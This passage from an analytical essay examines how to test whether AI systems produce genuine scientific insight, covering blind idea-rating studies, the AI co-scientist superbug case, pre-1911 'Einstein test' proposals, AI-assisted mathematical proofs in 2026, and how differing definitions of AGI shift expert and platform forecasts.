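Researchers tried several other designs in 2026. *IdeaTaste* (2026) puts AI proposals and real papers from 2026 into the same format and has 11 reviewers rate them blind, with two reviews per document. Some of the AI proposals overlap with one of the papers, so reviewers can rate two versions of much the same idea. Published papers are also a tougher standard than ideas researchers had to produce within ten days.

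*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compares four methods of generating ideas. Ten raters wrote 40 blind reviews, and an automated system then tried to turn each idea into a short research note. This is far cheaper than paying people for a hundred hours of work per idea. But each idea got only about one human review, which is very little given how much Si's reviewers disagreed. An LLM judged the finished notes, though the researchers checked that judge against 50 human experts.

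*HindSight* (2026) scores ideas by comparing them with later papers instead of relying on opinions about their quality. An idea gets a high score if it closely matches an influential later paper, and zero if it matches nothing. By this standard, LLM judges overvalued ideas that merely sounded novel. The drawback is that a brilliant proposal nobody else thought of would get the same zero as a useless one, so the method works better for detecting good anticipation than for detecting rare insight.

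Individual ratings can also miss a lack of variety. A system might write a hundred good proposals that are all variations on one theme, and reviewers who each saw only a few might never notice. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the whole spread of LLM ideas with that of ideas in human papers.

### The superbug test

The most famous claim of an AI insight in 2025 came from a test with a known answer. That February, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) announced a Google system in which several LLM agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already tried it on a question they had spent years answering: how mobile pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs get into so many species of bacteria. This movement between species can help antibiotic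 resistance to spread.

A cf-PICI builds a shell like the head of a virus but not the tail it needs to enter a bacterium. The team had found, but not published, that cf-PICIs take tails from different kinds of phage (a virus that infects bacteria). The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, so taking a different kind of tail can give the cf-PICI a new host. Two days after the team described the problem, the system gave them five hypotheses, and the first matched their answer. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that the hypothesis was unique to the team and that they had shared it with nobody.

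This was true of the final hypothesis, but the team had already published an important part of it. In 2023 they had reported that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, and they included that paper in the material they gave the system. At the time, they thought the tails came only from phages infecting the same cell. The system therefore had to drop that restriction and see that tails from other phages could explain how cf-PICIs spread between species, but it was given the idea that cf-PICIs take tails. *ay ay ay ai*, a post on a microbiology blog, notes that all the background information in the prompt was already public. Penadés has acknowledged that the pieces had all been published and that the system put them together.

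The choice of question also helped, because the team knew that it had a satisfying answer and that they would recognise the answer when they saw it. Scientists who choose a research problem usually know neither. The system ranked the matching hypothesis first, which mostly answers the objection that it is easier to find a match among five hypotheses than in one. If each of the five had a 10% chance of sounding like the right answer, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did.

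Comparing two days with several years is also misleading because the scientists spent much of those years proving their hypothesis, whereas the system only proposed it.

The scientists tested the system on a problem they had solved but not published because they could check the system's answer at once, whereas validating a new hypothesis can take decades (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*). According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was so surprised by the result that he emailed Google to ask whether it had got into his computer, and it had not. His colleague Tiago Costa told the BBC that the main hypothesis mirrored their experimental results (quoted in Horizons, *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*, 2025). Penadés said that the other four hypotheses all made sense too, and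 that his team was now working on one that it had never considered.

Many human insights consist of putting two published findings together. The case is good evidence that the system could take a short but valuable step that specialists had missed for a time. It is weak evidence that the system could have found the problem, or solved it without the 2023 paper. Running the same prompt many times without that paper would show how much the paper helped.

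A test is more convincing when nobody knows the answer beforehand. Google DeepMind describes one in which Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. He picked two drugs and the AI system picked three. Neither of his worked on human liver cells in the laboratory, but two of the system's did. With only five drugs, two of which worked, random picking would put both among the system's three 30% of the time.

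In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) also asked experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 research problems. Google's system did best, with an average rank of 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5. One commenter in Demski's thread wondered how such a narrow lead fitted with the remarkable discoveries in the headlines. This may be partly because the headlines came from a few successful cases, while the ranking covered all 11 problems.

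### Finding the good ideas

Section 4 ended with a hypothetical AI system whose conjectures are good one time in a thousand. Suppose it produces 100,000 conjectures, and a filter passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Then 90 of the 100 good conjectures get through, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 bad ones. Fewer than 2% of the conjectures that pass are good, even though the filter is right about 95% of the time.

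In general, if *p* is the share of ideas that are good, *s* the share of good ideas that pass and *f* the share of bad ideas that pass, then:

share of passed ideas that are good = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Someone who checked the passed ideas one by one would go through about 56 for each good one. If every check took 103 hours, as in Si's follow-up, finding each good idea would take about 5,800 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

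Generating more ideas doesn't help with this, because the good and bad ones increase in proportion. Passing the 10% of good ideas that the filter now rejects would only raise the share to just under 2%. The filter has to reject more bad ideas, or the system has to produce a higher proportion of good ones. Cutting *f* from 5% to 0.5% raises the share to about 15%, and so does raising *p* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, *f* would have to be about 0.09% for half of the passed ideas to be good.

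Real filters may be much worse than this one. Si's reviewers agreed with one another 56% of the time. As a rough illustration, a filter that passed 56% of good ideas and 44% of bad ones would raise the share of good ideas from 1 in 1,000 to only 1.3 in 1,000. Automated judges don't obviously solve the problem. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* reports that one automated novelty score correlated at 0.38 with experts' ratings of 93 ideas, no better than a small general-purpose model's scores did.

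Combining filters can work very well if their mistakes are unrelated. After a second filter as good as the first, nearly a quarter of the remaining ideas would be good, and after a third, about 85%. But if every judge favors ideas that sound novel, a bad idea that gets past one will probably get past the others, and the second and third filters will add little. An experiment makes a better second filter than another reader because its result doesn't depend on how the proposal sounds.

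Tao made a similar argument to Patel. He said AI has made generating ideas almost free, as the internet did for communication. People can now produce thousands of theories about a scientific problem, so the bottleneck is now checking them and working out which ones advance the subject. Scientists can debate a single paper and reach agreement within a few years, but they can't do that for a thousand new papers a day. Google DeepMind, which promotes AI scientists and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty, agrees that ideas have become easy to generate while testing them remains slow in most sciences. For example, cells still take time to grow, even in an automated laboratory.

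Tao's historical examples show why the checking is hard to automate. Kepler first believed that the sizes of the planets' orbits followed from the five regular solids, such as the cube. He gave up this beautiful theory only because Tycho Brahe's unusually precise observations showed that it was off by about 10%. Later, Johann Bode fitted a simple formula to the planets' distances from the Sun. Uranus and Ceres, discovered afterward, both matched it, but Neptune turned out to be far from where the formula predicted, and the earlier matches had been a coincidence.

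A good idea can also fail an early test. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, but his predictions were less accurate than those of the Earth-centred system until Kepler replaced his circles with ellipses. A filter that scored theories by accuracy alone would have rejected Copernicus's theory. Tao doubts that anyone can judge how fruitful an idea is in isolation, because that depends on what other people later do with it.

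Mathematics is a partial exception, since a computer can check a formal proof almost without error. That brings *f* close to zero for correctness, so a system can still be useful if it makes thousands of wrong attempts for each proof it finds. Checking a proof doesn't show whether the result is important, so mathematicians still have to decide which correct results are worth reading.

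## Testing AI systems by discovery

Experts who rate research ideas often disagree, and they can't tell from a proposal whether the idea will work. Two kinds of test rely less on their opinions. In a rediscovery test, an AI system trained only on old text has to find something that scientists discovered later. In an open-problem test, the system has to solve a problem nobody has solved, and a proof or an experiment shows whether it succeeded.

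### Good students and good questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the case for such tests in *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025). He had been a top student up to his PhD, and then discovered he was a mediocre researcher. He could predict what examiners would ask, but he couldn't invent much that wasn't already in a book, and he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks current AI models are the same kind of student. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, reward them for finding known answers, whereas breakthroughs come from questions that nobody has thought of or dared to ask.

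One of his examples is CRISPR, which biologists had long regarded as an immune system in bacteria. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes, an idea no exam question would have asked for, and won a Nobel Prize.

Wolf's evidence about people is weak. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for ETH Zurich, but Einstein was only 16 and did very well in mathematics and physics. The long-term studies in section 4 also found that children with extremely high scores later published and patented more than other able children. But Wolf's point about tests doesn't depend on this evidence, because an answer key leaves out new ideas whether a person or an AI takes the exam.

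Wolf also listed achievements that wouldn't change his mind. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a brilliant move, now known as "move 37". Wolf considers it an excellent answer to a question defined by the rules of Go, and thinks the equivalent of a breakthrough would be to invent Go. He repeated this comparison in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He also expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' proofs, but said this wouldn't count either. In mathematics, he wanted a connection between unrelated fields that opens up a new area of research.

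### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind similarly said, in an interview covered in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, that solving a conjecture isn't enough and that AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he proposed a test: train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he would consider a system that managed this to be AGI. He expects one to pass within the next decade, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026).

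The cutoff prevents the model from simply recalling the theory. Today's models have been trained on many explanations of general relativity, so a correct derivation doesn't show whether they could have discovered it themselves. The test also avoids most arguments about whether the idea is good, because physicists have had a century to check general relativity and build on it.

Examiners could score the test with numbers. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist, describes two early successes of general relativity. The theory explained a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century, and it predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate. The starlight figure is the better test because nobody measured the bending until 1919. Astronomers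 in 1911 already knew about Mercury's drift, so a system could adjust a wrong theory until it matched.

The same prediction shows a problem with using 1911 as the training cutoff. That year, Einstein published an earlier calculation of how much the Sun bends light, and got the Newtonian value, which is half the correct one. He relied on an idea he had published in 1907, that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable to someone inside a small closed room. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would therefore start with one of general relativity's central ideas.

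In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) treats that idea as the hard part. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes induction (generalising from data), deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions) and abduction (inventing an explanation). He thinks language models are good at induction, are quickly mastering deduction, and can pick the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. But he argues that they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he concedes a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. If he is right, a system could pass Hassabis's test without making the leap that Zahavy considers impossible. To test for that leap, researchers would have to choose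 a cutoff before 1907.

Zahavy thinks the leap is impossible mainly because AI models learn by correcting errors in their predictions, and Einstein had almost no errors to correct. Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well, and some astronomers blamed the drift in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks an AI would have done the same.

But physicists had another reason to doubt Newton's theory. In that theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, while Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A system that checked theories against one another could have detected this conflict without new data. It would still have had to find an idea that resolved the conflict, so Zahavy may be right about the difficulty, but the shortage of data doesn't prove it.

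Another weakness of Hassabis's test is that developers already know the answer. They could try training methods until one produced general relativity, and that method might never lead to another discovery. *The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, proposes a stricter procedure. Developers first submit their system's design and training procedure, and a committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough. The system receives a filtered collection of everything known before the breakthrough. Examiners would also need to limit the number of answers. If a system offered a thousand theories, one might be right, and examiners who already knew the answer could easily pick it out.

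### Models trained on old text

Several researchers have built language models that could take such tests, though the models are small. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 and *GPT-1905*, and describes the latter as a model that "has never heard of special relativity or the photon". In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present what they believe is the largest model of this kind. In the table, parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

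| Model | Intended cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion tokens |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

Hla trained GPT-1900 further on old physics texts, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to teach it to reason about contradictions in physics. The prompts presented evidence that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot objects and radioactive decay. The model had to work out why the old physics failed. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

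These prompts contain a large hint. Suppose a physicist in 1900 could have listed a thousand puzzling observations, most of which turned out to have dull explanations. Someone picking three at random would choose the three used in the prompts about once in 166 million tries. Hla's model didn't have to choose, because a person who knew the later physics had already done so. A good score is therefore evidence that the model can explain a problem once someone has pointed it out, which is much less than Wolf asked for. Hla also took this version of the model from the point in training where the evaluation score peaked, which tends to overstate the model's ability slightly.

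A second difficulty is that later text can leak into the training data. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter model, reports that the standard base model's 22 billion tokens of training data included some text from after 1900. The model that scored 0.58 also started from a base model trained on 22 billion tokens, so leaked physics may have helped it.

Levine and colleagues filtered their text with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later material got through. An earlier version of talkie could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books are one way such facts get in. The researchers also tested how well the model predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events.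 It did worse on events after 1930, which suggests that they had kept most later knowledge out. But an average over thousands of events would hardly change if a few pages about one discovery had slipped through.

Old text is also scarce and full of errors, because someone has to scan it from paper. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on standard machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The text used to train Talkie and GPT-1905 was also all or almost all in English, whereas Einstein published his main papers on relativity in German. A 1911 model built the same way would lack much of what he and his colleagues had read.

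Even if the old text contained nothing modern, modern ideas could enter later in training. To train talkie for conversation, its creators used Anthropic's Claude to judge its answers and take part in practice conversations. They acknowledge that this influences its behaviour. After this kind of training, an earlier version answered in the style of modern online lists.

Talkie can't take Hassabis's test because its training text goes up to 15 years after general relativity. Its creators suggest asking such models for later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Turing described in 1936. They report no results from this yet, but they have tried an easier test, in which they showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts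 per problem, the models solved a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Failure by such a small model would be weak evidence about AI in general. Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design but trained on web text, which could serve as a control. If the twin couldn't follow general relativity even after reading about it, there would be no reason to expect talkie to discover it. A clean success would be far more informative, because it would show that at least one system of this kind can make such a discovery.

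### From known answers to open problems

AI systems have little room left to improve on many tests with known answers. In September 2026, Epoch AI declared Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, saturated, meaning that leading systems score too highly for it to distinguish them. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that in some cases where it disagreed with the experts, they found mistakes in their own solutions.

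Researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics benchmarks. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that only 12 were genuine errors of physics. The rest came from faults such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and bad grading. John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. He thinks interesting physics starts before a problem is well defined, when someone meets something confusing and builds a model to explain it.

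First Proof, a mathematics challenge from early 2026, came closer to real research. Its ten problems came from specialists who had already solved them, and at least a couple had been open for years before that, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI judged at least five of its model's ten attempts likely to be correct, but another it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Researchers sometimes asked the model to clarify or refine its reasoning, so it didn't work entirely alone.

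Open problems have no answer key. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or about 3%, within the fixed budget. With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.4% to 10%. A problem is included only if every mathematician who tried it had failed, so 3% was better than any person had done on this set. The contrast with Tier 4 therefore doesn't prove that AI lacks insight.

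Outside such fixed sets, results came quickly in 2026. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Paul Erdős's problem number 1196, which was 60 years old. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that the model supplied the main step, which leading mathematicians then checked. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, each solved with less than $2,000 of computing. It said the main result on each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

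### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next large release, on 6 October 2026, included that number. It consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of results. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group corresponds to one problem, OpenAI claimed progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. This isn't directly comparable with Epoch's 3%, because OpenAI chose its own problems and counted partial solutions.

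The claimed results on famous problems include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known unsolved problem about prime numbers.

Mathematicians could not check all 722 manuscripts at once. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and a company representative said it had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

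The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised are 2.4% of the total, but that figure is a poor estimate of the error rate. It includes only problems that OpenAI found almost immediately, and mathematicians often need months or years to check a major proof. The sign error also shows that mistakes in such a collection aren't independent, since one can undermine several papers. OpenAI supplied versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Errors like the sign error are far less likely to remain in those versions.

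Opinions on the value of the results vary. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the collection included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse them. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that others doubt the papers are clear enough for people to build on. But Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, said he had never expected to see the weaker Riemann result proved in his lifetime. So at least one of the 722 manuscripts addressed a question that specialists cared about deeply.

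### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the full hypothesis. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Under the hypothesis, every point where the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero lies on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This limits how far the number of primes below any given value can differ from mathematicians' best estimate.

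The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct and proved the right statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they had run it through several independent checkers. Checking the statement matters because a correct proof can prove something other than what people wanted, as in the Fermat example in section 2.

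Whether the proof contains a great new idea is much harder to determine. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a connection between unconnected areas. Either would be close to what Wolf said he would accept. But mathematicians were thinking of how people would have to prove the hypothesis, and a machine might prove it by an enormous calculation instead. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it will give mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

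His account does suggest more than blind search. He began with a simpler setting and steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Claude made an important suggestion near the end. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft of a second proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. If the draft is right, mathematicians can compare the two proofs to see whether they depend on the same idea.

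### A new idea or a wide search?

Mathematicians also reach insights by trial and error, so we can't conclude much about whether a result is an insight from the fact that it came from a search. It is more useful to ask how much of the result would help someone else avoid the search.

This can be tested. Take the step that seems to matter most, write it down in a page or less, and give it as a hint to a system that hasn't seen the proof. Then compare how many attempts the system needs with and without it:

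value of the hint = log₂(attempts without it / attempts with it)

If the system needs 10,000 attempts without the hint and 10 with it, the hint is worth about 10 bits, or ten halvings of the search. If it still needs 8,000 attempts with the hint, the hint is worth only 0.3 bits, and the system probably found the proof more through persistence than through that step. The hint has to be short, because one that contained the whole proof would eliminate the search. Researchers would also have to check the literature to see whether the step is new, since an old idea can be just as useful. To measure depth as well as usefulness, they could try the same hint on related problems, similar to the suggestion in section 2 to ask whether a solver can reuse what it has learned.

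Price's Erdős problem looks like a good candidate, because mathematicians can identify the main step and know that the model supplied it. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the experiment properly for most of the 722 manuscripts. The company hasn't released the model or published its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompts helped.

The amount of computing is a rough clue to how the model found its results. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failures took as much computing, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups of results. That is far too little to try every possible proof, so the model must have chosen its approaches well. But a model can choose well among known techniques without inventing one, and it can make many more attempts in three hours than a person can.

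### Who gets the credit

Alpöge steered the work, and Claude made technical advances involving some mathematics he hadn't mastered, so neither can claim sole credit for the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award him the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute's rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

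Credit is harder to assign when earlier human work may have reached the model. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both statements could be true, since Claude could have added to the group's findings. Whether the case is evidence of AI insight depends on what the group had already worked out and which step came from Claude. It would help to compare dated laboratory records with the complete conversations, and to repeat the task with a model that had no access to the group's findings. If that model still found the system, this would be strong evidence that it could make the discovery itself.

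Neither check would settle who deserves scientific recognition, which normally goes to whoever found something first. A rediscovery test can still work, because a system that independently repeats a discovery has shown the same ability as one that makes it first. This is Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the thinker and ideas that are new to history.

### When nature has to decide

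A computer can check a proof in a day, but testing a theory about nature requires evidence from outside the computer. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum physics. He had worked on it with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), he claims that his approach gives finite answers where calculations normally give infinities and reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt.

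Reproducing a known formula, like accounting for Mercury's orbit, counts in a theory's favour, especially if nobody adjusted the theory to fit. But it is weaker evidence than correctly predicting something nobody has measured. Physicists already have several mathematical theories of quantum gravity but, as Science 2.0 points out, no experimental evidence to choose between them. A better theory from an AI system would face the same lack of evidence.

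AI may shorten the wait in fields where experiments are easy to run. At Yale, Claude controls the laser pulses that researchers fire at a rubidium atom and collects the data, and it can do a week of human work in a night. But people chose the atom, the laser and the question. The physicist Suvrat Raju thinks that today's models lack scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth investigating, according to Sky News Arabia. Researchers could test this by giving an AI system and a group of physicists equal time on the same apparatus and letting each choose its own experiments. Several years later, specialists who didn't know who had chosen which experiments would judge the findings.

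## How the choice of definition changes a forecast

Two people can agree about what AI systems have discovered so far and what they will probably do by 2030, but still give very different answers about whether AI will be more intelligent than any scientist by then, because the two people may have different events in mind.

### A forecast as a weighted average

Suppose Ana and Ben both see a 60% chance that AI will surpass every scientist in task ability by 2030, and a 10% chance that it will surpass them in high-quality insight. Ana thinks the question is 90% likely to mean task ability, while Ben thinks this is only 10% likely. If both allow for either reading, their forecasts are weighted averages:

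P = *w*·*a* + (1 − *w*)·*b*

Here *a* is the chance for task ability, *b* is the chance for insight, and *w* is the weight on the first reading.

- Ana: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%
- Ben: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

They are 40 points apart even though they agree about AI. The weight they give each reading might be a guess about what the question's author meant or how a judge will eventually decide. Many people probably never think about it and answer whichever reading occurs to them first. That puts all their weight on one reading, and the gap can grow to 50 points.

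Averaging forecasts often helps because individual errors partly cancel, but Ana and Ben's average, 35%, is too low for task ability and too high for insight by their own estimates. The average also depends on who takes part. Seven people who agree with Ana and three who agree with Ben would average 43%, or 27% with the numbers reversed. If a survey reached more programmers one year and more theorists the next, its result could move by 16 points without anyone changing their mind.

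A single forecaster can also seem to change her mind in the wrong direction. Say new results persuade Ana to raise her estimate for task ability from 60% to 90%, and for insight from 10% to 15%. But she is now so used to AI doing well on tests that she doubts this is what "intelligent" means, so she changes her weights from 90% task ability and 10% insight to 50% each. Her forecast falls from 55% to 52.5%, which makes her look slightly more sceptical although she now thinks both events are more likely. People similarly gave chess less weight as a sign of intelligence once computers became good at it.

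Forecasts of dates can be even more misleading. A forecaster might expect AI to reach the task-ability standard between 2027 and 2037 and the insight standard between 2040 and 2080, with every year in each range equally likely. If she gives task ability a weight of 60% and insight 40%, her combined forecast reaches a 50% chance in 2035. If she reverses the weights, it reaches 50% in about 2047.

### Every task and every occupation

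In the largest published survey of AI researchers, forecasts differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

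This is strange, because occupations consist largely of tasks. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, and respondents to both questions were told to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may have considered physical work when asked about jobs but not when asked about tasks, or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

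None of these explanations involves insight. The evidence that it plays some part is weak. People most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and in the sciences (77), but those fields include plenty of routine work, and AI researchers may overestimate how hard their own field is to automate.

The gap has appeared in all four surveys in the series. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents. The latest came out in September 2026, but its 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers can't fully explain the gap.

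| Survey taken in | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast dates in the last row are the newest from this series, but the survey behind them came before all the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. It also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its respondents.

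The form of the question also changed the forecast substantially, even when the definition stayed the same. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed years and asked for the probability that machines would do every task by then. They gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for the years. The 50% date was 34 years away when the years were fixed and 17 years away when the probabilities were fixed. The published date of 2047 combines the two results with equal weight, so it matches neither half's collective answer.

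The same survey may also show an apparent change of mind like Ana's. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Yet for 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, the average date moved only one year. If AI progress had made respondents more optimistic, we might expect their forecasts for particular abilities to move more than that. One possible explanation is that respondents understood the broad questions differently in 2023. But distant dates also have more room to move, and the 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two.

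### Forecasting platforms and expert panels

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two questions about AGI with different criteria. On its question list of 26 July 2026, the community forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The forecast for the "first general AI system", which has stricter criteria, was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus tend to give early dates for AGI because they need criteria that somebody can check, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. A platform therefore has to choose a narrower target than most people's idea of AGI, and narrower targets are easier to reach. Written criteria also make changes in forecasts easier to interpret. The review reports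 that Metaculus forecasts for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A looser understanding of "AGI" is less likely to explain this shift than it would be in a survey without written criteria.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records.

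Those dates assume that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, and 2050 is the median date if it happens. Combining the two figures gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the date at which the overall chance reaches 50% must be later.

That forecast is also about whether panellists will agree, and they will each interpret the definition in their own way. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct a figure because it confused the probability of an outcome with panellists' judgement of it. A comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* says that the post originally presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panellists would say that such a scenario best matched reality.

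The share of panellists a forecaster expects to report rapid progress can be much higher than her probability that it will happen. For example, she might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 95% of panellists to say it happened if it does and 15% to say so if it doesn't. Her forecast of the share would then be 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%, more than twice the probability she gives to the event.

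Here are the main forecasts together:

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Researchers surveyed in December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
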